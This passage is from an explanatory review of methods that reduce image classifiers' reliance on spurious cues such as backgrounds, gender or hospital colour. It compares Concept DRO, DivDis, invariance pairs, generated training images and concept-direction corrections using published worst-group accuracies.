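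The inferred labels also work with other training methods. Yang and colleagues used them in Correct-N-Contrast in place of the first model's predictions and got 86.2% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. With full group labels, their runs of Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.7% and 88.4%. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Concept DRO, so all of these results come from its developers.

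### How accurate the inferred labels are

The paper and its supplement give different figures for the accuracy of the inferred labels. *Precision* is the share of images with a given group label that belong to that group, and *recall* is the share of the group's images that get the label. Both figures are averages.

| Dataset | Precision, main paper | Recall, main paper | Precision, supplement | Recall, supplement |
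|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 87.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 83.9% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 78.0% | 78.5% | 85.2% | 82.3% |

Yang and colleagues state that the supplement's figures are for the validation set. They don't state which images the main paper's figures cover, but they are most likely the training set. On the digits, average precision is ten points below recall, which is hard to produce unless some groups are far smaller than others. The training set has such small groups, but the validation set doesn't because its colours are random. Group sizes can't explain the difference on CelebA, where both sets have the same skew. The cause there may be that a network's features differ between images it has trained on and new ones.

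If the main paper's figures are averages over the four Waterbirds training groups, they also give a rough idea of where the errors are. If the two majority groups have the same recall, and so do the two minority groups, the averages imply a recall of about 97% for the majority groups and 71% for the minority groups. The "waterbirds on land" pseudo-group would then contain about 40 of the 56 waterbirds that are actually on land, along with 34 that are on water.

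Such a group is still useful, even though only 54% of its images belong in it. Giving the four pseudo-groups equal weight would raise the true minority groups' share of the training weight from 5% to about 28%. The log-odds from the background would fall from 2.94 to 0.96. This is close to the effect of balancing with 5% of the attribute labels wrong, and it helps explain why inferred labels do nearly as well as true ones.

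### How many pictures are enough

Yang and colleagues varied the total number of pictures from 4 to 200, split evenly between the two sets. With four pictures, two of land and two of water, Concept DRO beat the standard version of GEORGE on both Waterbirds and CelebA. With 40 pictures, it was competitive with Correct-N-Contrast, which uses the whole labelled validation set. The researchers attribute this partly to the network's features, which already represent the training data before any of the pictures are used.

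A short calculation shows why so few can be enough, and also what extra pictures can't fix. Take the simpler CAV, the difference between the two sets' average features. It is the sum of three parts: the true direction $d$ from water to land in the dataset, a systematic error $b$ because the pictures come from a different source, and a random error because there are only $n$ pictures in each set. If the pictures in each set scatter around their average with total variance $\sigma^2$, the random error has an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2/n$. If the three parts are roughly at right angles, the cosine similarity between the CAV and the true direction is about

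$$\frac{\|d\|}{\sqrt{\|d\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}}.$$

The table assumes that $\|d\| = \sigma$.

| Pictures in total | No systematic error | Systematic error as large as $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Random error almost disappears by 40 pictures, but adding pictures doesn't reduce the systematic error. The set-size experiment used the prompts that best matched each dataset, so it doesn't show that four carelessly chosen pictures would be enough.

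### Which pictures to use

Yang and colleagues tested the choice of pictures separately, with 100 pictures each time. They compared three kinds of prompt with images taken from the training set itself. (The main text prints the same Waterbirds prompt for the nearest and most distant levels. The prompts below are from the supplement.)

| Source | Waterbirds prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA prompts | CelebA |
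|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | none | 89.3% | none | 87.2% |
| Near | bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean, lake | 88.5% | female or male celebrity face | 87.9% |
| Somewhat near | landbird or waterbird habitat | 80.1% | female or male celebrity | 87.2% |
| Distant | land or water background | 53.1% | female or male person | 75.6% |

They conclude that practitioners do not need to choose concept sets carefully, because the "somewhat near" pictures gave similar accuracy to images from the training set. That holds on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the same switch lowered accuracy by 9.2 points and left Concept DRO below Just Train Twice, and the most general prompts gave a worse classifier than ERM.

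The prompts differ more in the knowledge they require than in the effort of writing them. Yang and colleagues could write "bamboo trees" because they knew from the documentation that the dataset's land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. A generator asked for a "land background" may produce fields, hills or desert, and this network may represent pictures with an open horizon as closer to a lake than a forest. The supplement describes the "habitat" prompts as what someone would write after browsing some of the images and learning that they show landbirds and waterbirds. These prompts are likely to add birds to the pictures, which would tilt the CAV as in the two-dimensional example.

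This weakens the claim that developers can curate concept sets without access to the training data. They may not need to label that data, but on Waterbirds they did need to know what the backgrounds look like. It also limits how far they can reuse a concept set. The general "person" pictures are the easiest to reuse for another task, but the result on CelebA was 12 points lower with them than with celebrity faces.

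Group DRO's strong L2 penalty probably explains how bad pictures can lead to a worse result than ERM's 62.6%. With that penalty, a network does poorly on the smallest group unless group DRO has the right groups to counteract it. If the inferred backgrounds are close to random, the penalty remains, but group DRO does little more than balance the classes.

Validation accuracy would not reveal this to the developer, because it depends on the same inferred labels. Suppose the labels were random and the classifier had the ERM accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported. Each waterbird pseudo-group in the balanced validation set would then be split about equally between waterbirds on land, with 72.6% accuracy, and waterbirds on water, with 96.3%. The developer would see a worst-group accuracy of about 84% when the true figure was under 73%.

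Checking the inferred backgrounds of 40 images by eye is an easy precaution. If 95% of the labels are right, about 38 should be correct, compared with about 20 if the labels are random.

### Do generated pictures represent the real attribute?

Astolfi and colleagues tested generated concept sets directly. They chose 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and collected 50 to 120 real images of each. They generated 200 images per concept with each of three image generators, using fixed prompt templates, and compared the CAVs from real and generated images in four pretrained networks.

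The average cosine similarity between real and generated CAVs was 0.54 for Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Similarity varied widely between concepts, from 0.16–0.31 for cast iron to 0.73–0.84 for church steeples. It was between 0.51 and 0.63 for foliage and water, the two concepts closest to the Waterbirds backgrounds.

CAVs from two batches of generated images were more similar to each other than CAVs from two batches of real images, whatever the batch size. Astolfi and colleagues take this as a sign that the generators don't capture the real variety of a concept. In terms of the calculation above, generated images have a small random error and a large systematic one. So if a developer generates a second set of images and gets the same CAV, that is little evidence that the CAV points in the right direction.

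Concept DRO's own generated sets worked well with specific prompts, so these results don't show that it needs real pictures. Part of the mismatch may come from the generator's style. Astolfi and colleagues used the same negative examples for real and generated concept images, so a generator's style would affect only the generated CAVs. Yang and colleagues generated both the land and the water pictures, so any style common to both should largely cancel out. Astolfi and colleagues also measured how well CAVs explain a classifier, and nobody has measured how much a given cosine similarity lowers worst-group accuracy.

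### What the pictures save, and what they don't

The training-set row in the table of prompts also allows a comparison with ordinary labels, because its 100 images are training images with known backgrounds. They gave 89.3% on Waterbirds, 0.8 points more than the best generated pictures, and 87.2% on CelebA, 0.7 points less. The outside pictures therefore save only the labels needed to find 50 land and 50 water images. About a quarter of the training images have water backgrounds, so finding 50 of those would mean labeling roughly 190 random images. At the 4.9 seconds per image that Xuan and colleagues measured, this takes about a quarter of an hour. Astolfi and colleagues needed five to ten minutes to generate 200 pictures of one concept on a single graphics card, so outside pictures save little time on a dataset like Waterbirds.

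Outside pictures are more useful when annotators can't look at the training images, because of privacy rules, for instance, or when the attribute's values are rare in the dataset. They may also help when several attributes are suspect, because the number of pictures needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes would need five pairs of concept sets, or 500 pictures, which a developer could reuse for another task. With two classes, the same attributes would create 64 groups, so choosing ten images from each, as SpurCon does, would take 640 labelled images, and some groups might not have ten. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one attribute at a time, and group DRO would still have to train on those tiny groups.

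Like group labels, this method requires someone to suspect the attribute first, so it would also have missed the scanners in the Mount Sinai X-rays. Some attributes are also hard to show without the class. For example, X-rays of chest drains, even from another hospital, will mostly show patients with a collapsed lung. This is another instance of the tilted case, in which the minority images are most at risk.

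The project page lists zero spurious attribute labels as required, but Concept DRO's training settings come from work in which every training and validation image had a group label. Concept DRO ran group DRO with an L2 penalty of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, both with a learning rate of 0.00001. Yang and colleagues took these settings from GEORGE, whose developers had taken them from Sagawa and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.1 controlled overfitting on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, and for their final comparison they chose among three penalties for each dataset by worst-group validation accuracy.

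Group labels used two papers earlier therefore helped shape Concept DRO's settings. GEORGE had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but a developer with a new dataset wouldn't have that advantage. The choice of penalty matters a great deal, because group DRO needs the strong penalty to work on CelebA even with true labels. The developer could choose a penalty by worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation labels, which might work when the pictures are good, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

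### Words instead of pictures

Networks trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, can compare a photograph with a phrase, so a developer can describe the attribute in words instead of collecting images of it. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) uses keywords to infer a group label for each image, then trains with group DRO. It reports better worst-group accuracy than methods that infer groups without supervision, and even than group DRO with the true labels, possibly because the true labels contain errors. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds heatmaps of the regions a classifier relies on, which improved the inferred groups. In a separate test where CLIP classified the images without further training, the heatmaps raised worst-group accuracy by 8% on Waterbirds and 1.2% on CelebA. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025)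 also infers the attribute from text descriptions, and uses the resulting pseudo-groups to correct a CLIP-like model.

Describing a cue in words avoids the flaws of generated pictures, but it works only if the cue has a name and appeared in the captioned training images. Forest and water easily meet both conditions, but a difference between two scanners may be easier to show with a few dozen X-rays than to describe.

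Other work tries to identify the spurious attribute automatically. *Discover and Cure* (2023) looks for concepts whose relation to the class is unstable across different parts of the data, treats them as spurious, and uses them to alter the training images. It reports gains of 7.5% over the best earlier methods on an object recognition task and 9.6% on skin lesions. The developer no longer has to suspect a particular cue, but must supply a list of concepts broad enough to include it.

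## Unlabelled images and image pairs from outside the training distribution

Concept DRO uses images from outside the training set only to infer group labels, so it still needs training images in which the background and the class do not match. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, two of the four groups are empty. Even with perfect labels, Group DRO then has no minority images to weight, and Just Train Twice has none to repeat. A classifier that uses the background fits the data as well as one that uses the bird, so choosing between them requires information from outside the training set. Researchers have tried unlabelled images with a different mixture of groups, pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute, and generated training images.

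### Heads that disagree

DivDis, the method in Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), trains one network with several final layers, or *heads*. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn the animal and another the background. Labelling a single image of a cow in the desert would then show which head to keep.

DivDis needs labelled training images and a set of unlabelled images with a different mixture of groups. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$, training minimizes

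$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\ne j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by predicting the same class for every unlabelled image.

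Suppose the two classes are equally common in the unlabelled images and the background is unrelated to the class. A bird head and a background head then have zero mutual information, while two background heads have $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so the loss favours heads that use different cues. If the background is perfectly correlated with the class in the unlabelled images too, a bird head and a background head make identical predictions. Their mutual information is also 0.69, so the loss is the same as for two background heads. DivDis therefore needs outside images in which the two cues disagree.

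To choose a head, a person labels the class of the 16 unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each of these images. On images that pair a digit with a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues, one label was enough. Labelling about 32 randomly chosen images also worked.

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training sets and used the validation images, without their labels, as the outside data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

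| Class (spurious attribute) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: "attractive" (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

The unlabelled images contribute a great deal to DivDis's gain on Waterbirds. They come from the validation set, which is balanced, so the background is unrelated to the class in these 1,199 images. The 16 labels alone don't explain the gain, because using them to choose between two independently trained models gave only 36.0%. DivDis with four labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128, but last-layer retraining didn't have the unlabelled images.

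On the ordinary benchmarks, DivDis scored 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA when Lee and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, compared with 62.5% and 40.6% for Just Train Twice. When they used group labels to choose the settings, DivDis stayed at 55.0% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice rose to 81.1%. DivDis probably did not improve because the CelebA validation images have the same skew as the training images, so they contain few new cases on which its heads can disagree.

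Obtaining a suitable mixture can itself require group labels. In a test on X-rays of collapsed lungs, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled set so that half the images showed a chest drain, so someone had to know beforehand which images showed one. Even so, AUC for patients without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

### How different the mixture must be

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the two cues agreed in the unlabelled images. DivDis did best when the cues agreed half the time. D-BAT, a related method that rewards heads for disagreeing on every unlabelled image, did best when the cues always disagreed. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy away from its best mixture, and both fell to chance as the cues approached complete agreement.

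This happens because each loss is lowest at a particular amount of disagreement. If the cues differ on only 5% of the unlabelled images, a head that classifies by the bird and a head that classifies by the background still have a mutual information of 0.49. DivDis can reduce the mutual information by making the heads disagree on images where the bird and the background agree, which moves at least one head away from the cue it should learn.

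Benoit and colleagues also found that switching from the best network and pretraining method to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. With the training data fixed, they could choose unlabelled images that made one type of network succeed and another do no better than chance. A developer therefore can't judge an outside set without considering the network.

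A later method, ACE, requires the developer to specify a minimum share of unlabelled images on which the cues differ. If that minimum is 10% of 1,000 images, ACE trains the heads to disagree only on the 100 images where they already disagree most. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested it on six image and text datasets with perfect correlations in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat DivDis and D-BAT when the cues differed on 10% of the images. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when the cues differed on at least half of the images, but did poorly when they differed on fewer. The developer still needs to know roughly how often the cues differ.

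### Pairs that differ only in the background

A developer who already suspects the background can show the network directly that it shouldn't matter. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, supply pairs of images with the same class and different spurious attributes, such as one bird on two backgrounds. For each image, they multiply every feature entering the final layer by its weight for each class. The resulting matrix $R$ records how much each feature contributes to each class's score. The corrective loss is

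$$\mathcal L_C = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_i \|R_i - R_i'\|_F + \mathcal L_U,$$

where $R_i$ and $R_i'$ belong to the two images in pair $i$, and $I$ is a batch of pairs. The term $\mathcal L_U$ keeps the matrices of images from different classes at least a set distance apart, so that the network can't satisfy the first term by treating all images alike.

Each training step has two updates. The first follows the gradient of the corrective loss, $g_C$. The second follows the ordinary training gradient $\nabla\mathcal L_T$, rescaled according to the share $\delta$ of pairs whose two images get different predictions:

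$$g_T = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\|g_C\|\,\dfrac{\nabla\mathcal L_T}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_T\|} & \text{if } \delta \ge \tau,\\[2ex] \nabla\mathcal L_T,\ \text{shortened to at most } 2\|g_C\| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and too many disagreements, the ordinary gradient is a tenth as long as the corrective one, so the correction dominates.

On a version of Waterbirds where bird type and background were perfectly correlated, 124 image pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%, while 40 pairs gave 83.9% and 1,208 gave 87.0%. The best competing method scored 56.7%, but it used a language model to guide the network and had no images of birds on swapped backgrounds. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the update rule and how much from those new images.

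Rescaling the gradient seems to matter. Without it, the same kind of pairs gave 33.1%, slightly below ERM. The evidence that switching between the two cases helps is weaker. The chosen threshold on Waterbirds was $\tau = 0$, so the first case always applied. On CelebA, the full method beat constant correction by 3.8 points, but its accuracy varied by about eight points between runs.

Image pairs were harder to make for CelebA because a person's gender can't be changed by pasting one image onto another. Surner and colleagues used an image editor to change each person's gender, then discarded pairs in which the editor had failed to do so or had also changed the hair colour, pose, skin tone or accessories. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 47.8% for ERM and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. They needed gender labels on the training images because they made the pairs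 from 1,300 images sampled from each group, including nearly all of the 1,387 blond men. For both CelebA and Waterbirds, they also chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

Imperfect pairs can still help. Surner and colleagues used coloured digits with deliberately noisy labels, on which no classifier could exceed 75% accuracy. ERM reached 16.1%. Making each pair by recolouring the same image gave 72.8%. Pairing different images of the same digit gave 67.2% when the images were similar and 62.6% when they were chosen at random.

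*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) makes such pairs for the whole training set. One program cuts out each bird, and an image generator paints four new backgrounds around it, which makes about 19,000 images for Waterbirds. The network first learns to give versions of the same bird similar features, and group DRO then trains it to classify. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO on the original images. When they skipped the pairing and used the generated images only as extra training data for group DRO, it fell to 89.6%. The method uses group labels for training and validation, and the researchers note that its results depend on the quality and variety of the generated images.

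### Generating the missing images

Generating more images of each class does little to improve worst-group accuracy. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, doubled the Waterbirds training set with images generated from the prompt "a photo of" and the class name, and worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. On CelebA it stayed at about 44%. Prompting for a rare combination of class and background isn't reliable either. When Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, prompted Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land, it often put the bird on water. The generator seems to have learned the same correlation as the classifier.

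*Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis* avoids naming the background. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, describe these steps:

1. Train a classifier with ERM and collect the training images it gets wrong.
2. Cluster these images within each class and sample some from each cluster.
3. Use a heatmap to find the region that led to the wrong prediction.
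4. Keep that region and have Stable Diffusion repaint the rest, using the correct class as the prompt.
5. Add the new images to the training set and train again.

If trees made the classifier call a waterbird a landbird, the image produced in step 4 should keep the trees and show a new waterbird among them. In the training images of MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, cats usually appear with beds or sofas. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

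| Training method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| ERM with new images, no heatmap | 68.8% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ERM with new images, heatmap | 75.3% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 66.2% | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| Just Train Twice with new images, heatmap | 78.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |

About half of the gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds, and most of it on CelebA, comes from repainting misclassified images without using the heatmap. The paper's text gives the CelebA gain over ERM as 9.7 points, but its table shows 24.0. The new images add only one or two points to Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA, perhaps because both methods start from the same mistakes. Neither method can start if the correlation between background and class is perfect, because the training set contains no images whose background is typical of another class.

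SAGE finds rare images by clustering instead. It groups the images in each class by their CLIP features and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to associate an invented word with each cluster. It then generates extra training images, mostly from small clusters, and a separate balanced set for refitting the last layer. Without group labels, it reached 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Like Concept DRO, it uses training settings derived from Sagawa and colleagues' tuning with group labels.

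Most of SAGE's gain comes from the balanced set. The extra training images alone raised Waterbirds accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network on generated images gave 85.9%. The effect of the balanced set's size is hard to predict. Eight, 12 and 16 images per invented word gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% on Waterbirds, and two per word on MetaShift gave 62.6%, slightly below ERM. Luo and colleagues also found that refitting on CelebA gave 82.6% with generated images and 62.8% with real validation images. But they used a simplified version of last-layer retraining, and Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with real images and the full procedure.

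Generated images help most when the correlation is nearly perfect. Basu and colleagues fine-tuned generators on clusters of images from each group, a method they call Clustered DreamBooth. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated images per group, then refitted its last layer on the real training set. They also tested versions of the datasets in which only one image in a thousand belonged to a minority group. For these versions, they generated images of waterbirds on land using generators trained on images of waterbirds on water.

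| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 99.9% correlation | CelebA, original | CelebA, 99.9% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. On a third set of faces, with gender as the class and age as the spurious attribute, Clustered DreamBooth scored 60.5% at the extreme correlation, compared with 67.8% without fine-tuning. Many of the generated faces were irrelevant or looked unlike the dataset. Basu and colleagues use CLIP to filter generated images by how well they match the class name and, where the group has enough real images, how well they match those too. On the original Waterbirds, keeping the best-matching three quarters gave 88.1%, compared with 84.9% for a random selection.

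Training on real and generated images together also lowered accuracy, which Basu and colleagues attribute to differences between the two sources. If most images of waterbirds on land are generated, a network could learn the generator's style as another spurious cue.

### What a person must supply

| Method | Outside material used for Waterbirds | Labels, apart from training class labels |
|---|---|---|
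| DivDis | 1,199 unlabelled images with balanced backgrounds | 16 class labels |
| Invariance pair guidance | 124 pairs | group labels for validation |
| Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis | images repainted from mistakes | no training group labels |
| SAGE | about 5,400 generated images | no group labels |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 15,000 generated images after filtering | group labels for training |

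Of these methods, only DivDis could exploit a cue nobody has named, even when the correlation is perfect. Unlabelled X-rays from another hospital might let it separate pneumonia from the scanner differences that Zech and colleagues found by chance. But the developer can't measure how often the cues differ without labelling some of the images.

Pairs require the developer to name the cue, but they are the easiest to check. Xuan and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds per image for naming a background. At that rate, looking at both images in each of 124 pairs would take about 20 minutes. Checking all of SAGE's images would take more than seven hours, so a developer would have to inspect a sample. The sample should come mainly from the rare clusters, because that is where the generator has the fewest examples to learn from and the classifier depends most on the generated images.

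## Concept directions and counterfactual images when data are scarce

Most of the methods described so far used more than 100 validation images from the smallest group to choose their settings. A hospital with 1,000 scans may have only two such images. Delzer and Bender focused their 2026 reproducibility study on this situation, comparing group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) with three methods based on research on explaining classifiers. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use a CAV to make a network ignore the spurious attribute, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates new training images.

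### Removing a direction from the features

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced P-ClArC. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) Let $v$ be the CAV for the spurious attribute, scaled to length 1, and $z$ an image's features at some layer of the network. P-ClArC replaces them with

$$h(z) = z - (v\cdot z)\,v + (v\cdot\bar z)\,v,$$

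where $\bar z$ is the average feature vector of images without the attribute. Every image then has the same component along $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

In the two-feature bird network used to illustrate Concept DRO, the first feature describes the bird, the second is positive for land, and the CAV is $(0,1)$. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is the bird feature minus twice the background feature. A waterbird on land with features $(1.2, 0.8)$ then scores −0.4, so the classifier labels it a landbird. P-ClArC sets the background feature of every image to about −1, the average for water, which raises this score to 3.2. But every image now looks as if it were on water, so a landbird on land with features $(-1, 1.2)$ scores 1 and is misclassified as a waterbird. Subtracting 2 from every score makes both classifications correct.

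Anders and colleagues designed the method for cues that appear in only one class, where the classifier needs no fine-tuning. When the cue varies within both classes, the layers after the projection may need fine-tuning. The earlier layers stay frozen so that the concept activation vector (CAV) remains valid.

Projecting out a tilted CAV also removes part of the bird feature. With the tilted CAV from the same example, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, a waterbird on water at $(1, -1.2)$ and a landbird on land at $(-1, 1.2)$ differ by 2 in the bird feature before the projection but by only 0.13 after it. Delzer and Bender reduce this risk by fitting the CAV to images from a single class.

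### Penalizing sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and trains the later layers not to respond to the attribute. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_{z}\,[\,m\cdot f(z)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the features, $m$ gives each class a weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product of the gradient and $v$ measures how fast the scores change as the features move along the CAV. In the bird example, the gradient is $(1, -2)$ for every image, so the product is −2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. Training reduces the penalty by shrinking the weight on the background.

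For a linear classifier, this has nearly the same effect as projection, because removing a direction from the features is equivalent to removing it from the weights, apart from a constant. RR-ClArC is more flexible because $m$ can limit the correction to one class. A network can then learn to ignore a timestamp when identifying a fish but still use it to recognize a digital clock.

In CelebA, a shirt collar is a clue that the hair is not blond. Dreyer and colleagues used the penalty to raise a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with collars from 58.3% to 75.3%, while projection gave 64.4%.

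*Concept Regularization* penalizes the same kind of sensitivity without group labels on the dataset. In *Regularizing Model Gradients with Concepts to Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) represent the attribute with a small set of pictures from a search engine or an image generator, as they later did in Concept DRO. They report that the method outperforms ERM. Pictures from outside the dataset might also help when it has too few minority images for a good CAV, but Delzer and Bender didn't test this.

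Either method needs an accurate direction to work. Dreyer and colleagues added cues to images artificially, which let them measure the true direction. In one network, the cosine similarity with the true direction was below 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers and above 0.9 for a CAV based on the covariance between features and labels. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) also found that covariance-based CAVs reduced a network's sensitivity to the cue the most. For a yes-or-no attribute, a covariance-based CAV points along the difference between the average features of images with and without it.

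For eight minority images and 392 majority images from one class, the calculation used for Concept DRO gives the CAV an expected cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the true direction if the distance between the two sets' averages equals the spread within each set. The similarity drops to 0.81 if the distance is half the spread and to 0.57 if it is a quarter. Eight minority images may therefore be enough for a simple cue, such as a bright background, but too few for a more varied one, such as gender.

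### Changing the image until the answer changes

A *counterfactual* is a version of an image altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, used counterfactuals to examine a network that sorted follicles in rat ovaries into primordial and growing ones. The distinction should depend on the layers of cells around the egg. Heatmaps had suggested that the network was using something else but didn't reveal what. The counterfactuals turned primordial follicles into growing ones by making them larger, which showed that the network relied on size.

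In the 2026 study, CFKD has five steps:

1. Train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased dataset.
2. Use it to make four counterfactuals of every training and validation image, varying the feature that changes.
3. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the class really changed.
4. If it didn't, add the counterfactual to the dataset with the original class label. Otherwise discard it.
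5. Fine-tune the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose the classifier switches from "blond" to "not blond" when the generator gives a blond woman a man's face. The teacher labels the new image "blond", which adds a blond man to the dataset. The teacher only has to recognize the class, so nobody needs to suspect the cue beforehand. The method can also add images to a group that has none. Bender, Delzer and colleagues found in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) that it still worked when the cue and the class were perfectly correlated.

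### Eight training images and two validation images

Delzer and Bender used five datasets.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | breast cancer metastasis or healthy tissue | hospital, visible in the image's colour |
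| Follicles | primordial or growing | size |

Every dataset except Follicles has 800 training images and 200 validation images, and comes in two versions. In the *symmetric* version, the attribute takes its usual value in 98% of each class, so each of the two minority groups has eight training images and two validation images. The log-odds from the attribute are 3.89, compared with 2.94 in the simplified Waterbirds. In the *asymmetric* version, the attribute is split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other, so only one group is small. This resembles the original CelebA, where only blond men are rare. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

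For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and applied every method to it. They chose the settings for all methods except CFKD by *average group accuracy*, the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, on the validation set.

The next table combines the results the study obtained using true group labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row averages the nine rows above it.

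| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
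| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
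| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
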